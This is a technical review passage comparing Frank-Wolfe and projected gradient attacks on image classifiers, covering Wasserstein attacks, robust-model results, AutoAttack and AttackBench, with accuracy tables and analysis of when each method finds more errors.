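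The first constraint accounts for all the brightness in the original image, $\Pi^\top\mathbf 1$ is the attacked image, and $B$ is the total brightness. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the attacker can move 0.5% of the brightness by one pixel, or 0.25% by two pixels.

Exact projection is hard partly because the transport plan is large, with 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 23 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph. Wu and colleagues let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood in the same channel, which leaves at most 25 entries per pixel value. The distance budget also makes projection hard because it constrains all the rows of the plan jointly.

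The projection algorithm adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. With $\lambda$ fixed, each row of the plan can be projected separately using a sort. If the resulting plan exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, and otherwise it lowers it. Each trial halves the range of possible values, and the algorithm typically stops after 15 trials.

The same idea nearly gives an LMO. At price $\lambda$, all the brightness at position $i$ should move to the destination $j$ with the lowest $g_j + \lambda C_{ij}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss. This requires no sorting, but it can fail when destinations tie. Suppose one lit pixel has brightness 1, the derivative is 1 there and $-1$ at its neighbour, and the budget allows half the brightness to move. At any price below 2 all the brightness moves, which exceeds the budget, and above 2 none does. At exactly 2 the destinations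 tie, and the rule doesn't specify how much to move.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a small entropy term, which makes each position spread its brightness smoothly over the destinations:

$$\Pi_{ij} = x_{\text{ori},i}\,\frac{e^{-(g_j + \lambda C_{ij})/\eta}}{\sum_l e^{-(g_l+\lambda C_{il})/\eta}}.$$

The attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1 and uses a smoothing parameter of $\eta = 0.001$. With 25 destinations, the entropy term can worsen the linear objective by at most $\eta B\log 25 \approx 0.0032B$. The gain is at most $2\varepsilon B$, which is $0.01B$ at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ but only $0.002B$ at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In the worst case, smoothing could cancel the gain at the smaller radius. The attack still succeeds there, which suggests that the actual error is much smaller than the bound.

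### Exact projection was stronger, the linear step faster

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter introduced the Wasserstein attack in 2019 with an approximate projection called projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues tested that projection on random 400-pixel images. The results should have been at distance 0.5 from the centre, but they were between 0.27 and 0.44. With small gradient steps, such a projection keeps pulling the image back towards the original.

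*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found another weakness in the earlier attack, which stepped along the gradient's signs with a step size tied to absolute pixel values. Larger steps made the attack stronger up to a point but slowed the approximate projection.

Wu and colleagues compared all three attacks on standard models. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the earlier attack, it uses the strongest setting that ran without numerical problems. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images.

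| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Earlier approximate PGD | Exact PGD | Frank-Wolfe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Exact PGD was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in every row. Frank-Wolfe was nearly as strong and much stronger than the earlier attack, so solving the subproblem well mattered much more than choosing between projection and linear minimization. Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference comes from the smoothing error and their use of a default step-size schedule for Frank-Wolfe.

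Each Frank-Wolfe step was faster. Testing one value of the dual variable took a half to a third as long in the linear minimization oracle (LMO) as in exact projection, and both usually needed 15 tests. Frank-Wolfe also made quick progress in its early iterations without tuning. PGD needed slightly fewer iterations with a carefully chosen step size, but finding that step size meant trying values from 0.001 to 1.

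Neither attack's transport plan limits how much brightness can arrive at one pixel, so pixels can end up brighter than white. Clipping them would remove brightness and leave the Wasserstein distance undefined. Wu and colleagues therefore finish both attacks with another projection, slower than the first, that enforces the legal range. This is the only projection in the Frank-Wolfe attack.

### Wasserstein attacks on robust models

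For robust models, the ranking of the attacks depends on how the model was trained. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on Frank-Wolfe attacks and of models trained on the earlier approximate attack.

| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Trained on | Exact PGD | Frank-Wolfe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Frank-Wolfe | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Frank-Wolfe | 59.7 | 66.8 |
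| MNIST, 0.5 | approximate PGD | 0.6 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Frank-Wolfe | 56.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | approximate PGD | 42.2 | 41.2 |

Exact PGD found more errors on the models trained on Frank-Wolfe attacks, perhaps partly because those models had learned to resist such attacks. On the other CIFAR-10 model, Frank-Wolfe was ahead by one point.

The 39.6% in the third row comes from the final projection. Frank-Wolfe had reduced accuracy to 0.0% before that step, compared with 0.3% for exact PGD. After projection, accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack rose with the radius, from 4.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 39.6% at 0.5. Any perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one, so the rise must come from the attack method.

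Faster steps made Frank-Wolfe practical for adversarial training. At the radii in the last two rows, the CIFAR-10 model trained on Frank-Wolfe attacks kept at least 56.8% accuracy against all three attacks, compared with 41.2% for the model trained on the approximate attack.

### Structured attacks in 2025 and 2026

In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) add to the attack loss a smooth penalty on the number of changed patches, which requires neither an LMO nor a projection onto a structured set. The patches overlap, so the attack can choose where a changed region begins and ends. They report 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and say that earlier group attacks, including FWnucl, either succeed too rarely or don't always produce structured perturbations.

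*Frame the adversary* (2026) measures a perturbation by its coefficients in a frame, a possibly redundant set of building blocks for images. It uses a variant of projected gradient ascent that steps in the steepest direction under that measure. Like signed PGD, it therefore solves the same subproblem as Frank-Wolfe but still uses a projection. The December 2025 comparison by Korotkova and Katrutsa covered only $\ell_p$ balls.

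### When the linear step pays

Suppose a gradient takes time $t_g$, an LMO call $t_L$ and a projection $t_P$. Frank-Wolfe is the faster attack if

$$N_{\text{FW}}\,(t_g + t_L) < N_{\text{PGD}}\,(t_g + t_P),$$

where $N_{\text{FW}}$ and $N_{\text{PGD}}$ are the numbers of steps the two methods need for equally strong attacks. A final projection, like the one in the Wasserstein attack, adds to both sides.

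For convex problems, Braun and colleagues say that Frank-Wolfe needs a number of linear minimizations comparable to the number of projections in projected methods. If the numbers are equal, Frank-Wolfe is faster by a factor of $(t_g+t_P)/(t_g+t_L)$, which can't exceed $1 + t_P/t_g$. By the operation counts above, this limit is about 1.04 for the nuclear norm with ResNet-50. In a Wasserstein attack where projection takes as long as the gradient and the LMO takes 40% of that time, the factor is 1.43, so Frank-Wolfe could take up to 43% more steps before it stopped being faster.

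Replacing projection with a linear step saves time when projection takes a substantial part of each iteration, the linear minimization oracle (LMO) is much faster, and any extra steps the attack needs don't cancel the saving. For a given threat set and image size, these conditions are harder to meet with a larger network, because the gradient time $t_g$ grows while the projection time $t_P$ stays the same.

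## Does it break robust models where PGD fails?

On the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball, a Frank-Wolfe step takes about as long as a PGD step, so the attack is worth adding to a robustness test only if it finds errors that PGD misses. No published experiment shows that it does, and none is thorough enough to rule out the possibility.

### What counts as an error PGD misses

Papers usually report only each attack's success rate, which doesn't show how many images Frank-Wolfe breaks that PGD doesn't. In the robust CIFAR-10 test from the conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 24.3% of images and PGD on 24.0%. The share that only Frank-Wolfe broke could be anywhere from 0.3%, if it also broke every image PGD did, to 24.3%, if no image was broken by both.

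A fair comparison gives both attacks the same threat set, loss and number of forward and backward passes, counting restarts. Both should return the best image found, which isn't always the last one. Both should also be tuned with equal effort. In their original white-box tests on MNIST, Chen and colleagues searched a grid of nine step sizes and four momentum values for Frank-Wolfe, but only six step sizes for plain PGD.

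Two PGD runs from different random starts won't break exactly the same images, so the natural control is a second PGD run. If Frank-Wolfe adds something beyond another random start, one PGD run plus one Frank-Wolfe run should break more images than two PGD runs with the same total number of passes.

*Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, tested a PGD attack with adaptive steps on three robust CIFAR-10 models. Turning the attack's random start on or off changed its $\ell_\infty$ success rate by up to 0.3 points, or 3 of 1,000 images. The difference between Frank-Wolfe and PGD in the conference paper's test was also 0.3 points, so it may be noise.

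### What similar losses imply

The main reason to expect no difference is that Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's restarts reach similar losses, and conjectured that no other gradient-only attack would do much better.

However, attacks that reach similar losses do not necessarily cause the same errors. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the true label has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. Above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, the true label has less than a tenth, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values the prediction can be right or wrong, so two attacks could both reach a loss of 1.5 on an image while only one changes the label.

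The conjecture also applies to only one loss at a time. An attacker who switches to a different loss follows different gradients and may end up at a different point.

Mądry and colleagues also measured the distances and angles between PGD's endpoints. The distances were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90°. If they measured the angles from the original image, these figures imply a distortion ratio of about 0.58, the same as for a uniformly random point. Many pixels may therefore have stayed near their random starting values. The distances would then partly reflect where the runs began, which would make them weaker evidence of many separate solutions.

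They also found that on the line between the endpoints of two separate runs, the classification loss was lower in the middle than at either end, though still well above that of a random point. This is a mildly bad sign for a method based on averaging. But Frank-Wolfe averages the LMO's outputs along a single path, and these may be much more alike than the endpoints of separate runs.

### Why both attacks head for the same corner

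Suppose a model's class scores are exactly linear functions of the image throughout the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The lead of a wrong class $j$ over the true class is then

$$m_j + \langle w_j, \delta\rangle,$$

where $m_j$ is the lead at the original image, usually negative, and $w_j$ is its gradient. The lead is largest at the corner $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_j)$, where it equals $m_j + \varepsilon\|w_j\|_1$. So if the model misclassifies any image in the ball, it also misclassifies one of these corners, and there is one corner for each wrong class. The same holds if legal pixel values shrink the ball to a smaller box.

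An untargeted cross-entropy attack follows the gradient $\sum_j p_j w_j$, summed over the wrong classes, where $p_j$ is the current probability of class $j$. Frank-Wolfe and signed PGD both move each pixel according to the sign of this sum. If the signs don't change during the attack, both methods push each pixel towards the same end of its interval, and the step rule only affects how quickly it gets there.

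The near-maximal distortion ratios of Frank-Wolfe attacks on robust networks suggest that these networks are fairly close to linear. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) also ran 20-step PGD attacks in *On Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, an early version of their training paper. On standard models, Frank-Wolfe's perturbation had a smaller $\ell_2$ length than PGD's for almost every test image, while on robust models both attacks produced longer perturbations.

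Where signs do change, Frank-Wolfe can be slower to reach a corner. Take a pixel whose sign is wrong in the first two of ten steps and right in the other eight. With $\gamma_k = 2/(k+2)$, the two wrong answers have weights $2/110$ and $4/110$, so the pixel ends at

$$\varepsilon\Big(1 - 2\cdot\frac{6}{110}\Big) \approx 0.89\,\varepsilon.$$

Signed PGD with a step of $\varepsilon/4$ first moves the pixel to $-0.5\,\varepsilon$, but it reaches $\varepsilon$ six steps later and stays there.

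This weakens Frank-Wolfe only slightly. If it happens at a fifth of the pixels, and their derivatives are of average size, the attack misses about 2% of the gain that the linear approximation predicts for moving from the original image to the corner. That could still determine whether the attack succeeds on an image very close to the decision boundary. The attacker can fix this by also testing the corner, which takes only one extra forward pass because the LMO has already computed it.

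Late sign changes have the opposite effect. If a pixel's gradient sign is constant for eight steps and then flips for the last two, Frank-Wolfe brings the pixel back to $0.31\,\varepsilon$, while PGD brings it back only to $0.5\,\varepsilon$. Each Frank-Wolfe step covers a fixed fraction of the distance to the new target, so the pixel moves quickly at first and slows as it gets closer.

Restarts also help Frank-Wolfe less with this schedule, because the first step erases the random starting point. The start affects the attack only through the gradient signs there, which on a robust model may be much the same as at the original image. PGD moves each pixel a limited amount from its random value, so the start affects its path for longer.

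### When the best image is inside the ball

The best perturbation may not be at a corner of the ball if the scores curve within it. A pixel's derivative may change sign partway through its interval, and the best value is then inside the interval. For example, suppose the classifier in the earlier two-pixel problem errs only when the attack loss is below $-0.9$. Signed PGD with a step of 0.5 gets stuck at $-0.875$ and fails, while Frank-Wolfe reaches $-0.986$ in its third step and succeeds.

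By the criterion above, this would be an error that PGD misses, but only if PGD keeps its step size fixed. If PGD halves its step after the second iteration, it reaches the exact solution in the third.

Targeted attacks can require an interior point even when the scores are linear. The target class has to score higher than every other class, and each comparison adds a linear condition. For example, one may require $\delta_1 > -0.1$, another $\delta_1 < 0.1$ and a third $\delta_2 > 0.5$. On the square with corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$, many perturbations satisfy all three conditions, but none of the corners does. Untargeted attacks avoid this problem because they need only one wrong class to score higher than the true one.

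### The published comparisons

The only direct comparison found of Frank-Wolfe and PGD success rates on a robust $\ell_p$ model is the conference paper's test on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted, so solutions inside the $\ell_p$ ball could have mattered, but the two had nearly equal success rates and used roughly the same number of gradient evaluations. The test did not set a common budget that included restarts and tuning, and the published results don't show which images each attack succeeded on.

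Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step attacks on robust models that could have provided an image-by-image comparison, but they analyzed the lengths of the perturbations instead. The final version of their paper tests its trained models with 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, not Frank-Wolfe, and compares Frank-Wolfe with PGD only as training methods.

A short search found only one relevant paper from the past twelve months, an $\ell_1$ comparison by Korotkova and Katrutsa that covers only standard models. They list $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ constraints among the settings they study, but their tables contain no Frank-Wolfe results for either norm.

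Results on other threat sets don't establish whether Frank-Wolfe breaks robust models where PGD fails. Exact PGD was usually a stronger Wasserstein attack on robust models than Frank-Wolfe, and the large differences between the two methods on the nuclear-norm ball probably arose because PGD was badly tuned.

None of these comparisons on robust $\ell_p$ models uses a fully matched budget. The evidence fits the expectation that the two attacks find mostly the same errors, but it consists of one close result on one model.

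### AutoAttack and AttackBench leave Frank-Wolfe out

The standard AutoAttack ensemble, which does not include Frank-Wolfe, runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The first is APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and the second is a targeted APGD that tries the most likely wrong classes one by one. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified image by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary as linear. The last, Square Attack, needs no gradients.

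AttackBench doesn't include Frank-Wolfe attacks either. The extended version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues doesn't list them among its attacks, so their absence from the rankings is not evidence of how strong they are.

The benchmark would be a good place to test whether Frank-Wolfe breaks robust models where PGD fails. It counts every forward and backward pass, and after 2,000 passes it stops an attack by returning correct predictions and zero gradients. It also stores the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so one could list the images on which Frank-Wolfe succeeds within $8/255$ and PGD doesn't, without rerunning the other attacks. For a fixed-budget attack, the benchmark normally tries ten radii with 200 passes each, which is enough for 100 Frank-Wolfe steps per radius. However, it runs attacks with their default settings, so tuning might still be uneven.

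Existing results also show why one implementation of each attack isn't enough. Cinà and colleagues tested versions of the same attack from six software libraries and the original authors. The table gives APGD's scores.

| Data and norm | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | Difference found in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 90.9% (original) | 26% (ART library) | one random start or five |
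| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original) | loss function |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original) | loss function |

In the $\ell_1$ row, the extra restarts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio, a loss based on the gaps between class scores. These differences are far larger than any plausible gap between Frank-Wolfe and PGD. A new attack could appear to beat PGD simply because the PGD code was worse or used a different loss.

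Some implementations also had bugs. One version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and the original Brendel-Bethge code crashed unless all its starting images were misclassified. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a model that passes a weak test may still be easy to fool, and they advise checking attack code carefully before relying on it.

### What has exposed the missed errors

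Robust models have errors that plain PGD misses. The CIFAR-10 models that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained with ten-step PGD were 4.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and 8.7 points less accurate at $16/255$. This is not a matched comparison, because AutoAttack uses many more passes through the network.

Melis and colleagues added AutoAttack's components one at a time to see where the extra errors come from. The table gives the success rate in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, without random starts. The last model in the table has a defence that obscures its gradients.

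| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| and targeted APGD | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
| and FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 |
| and Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

On the first three models, nearly all the extra errors come from targeted APGD. It has the same optimizer as the attack before it but a different loss. In terms of minimization, the loss for a wrong class $t$ is

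$$f = \frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})},$$

where $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the scores of the true and the target class, and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves $f$ unchanged, so a model can't weaken the attack simply by making its scores larger.

The corner argument suggests why attacking each wrong class separately works. Each wrong class has its own best corner, so separate attacks can try several corners. The cross-entropy gradient mixes the classes according to their probabilities and may lead to a corner that is best for none of them. Replacing PGD with Frank-Wolfe would not fix this, because Frank-Wolfe with the same cross-entropy loss would still use the mixed gradient.

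Targeted APGD also uses more computation, raising the average on the WideResNet from 196 passes per image to 1,440. But FAB and Square Attack then used another 5,243 passes on that model without breaking any more images, so extra passes alone don't explain the gain. A control that used the same number of passes to restart the cross-entropy attack would show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

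The evidence for adaptive steps is less direct. APGD, which halves its step size when the loss stops improving, scored higher than PGD in AttackBench, but the two attacks differ in more than their step sizes. Random starts made almost no difference in experiments by Melis and colleagues.

Gradient-free attacks are most useful when a model's gradients are misleading. On the sparse ResNet-18, Square Attack raised the success rate by 10.9 points after all three gradient-based attacks had finished. A white-box Frank-Wolfe attack uses the same gradients as PGD, so it would probably also perform poorly on this model.
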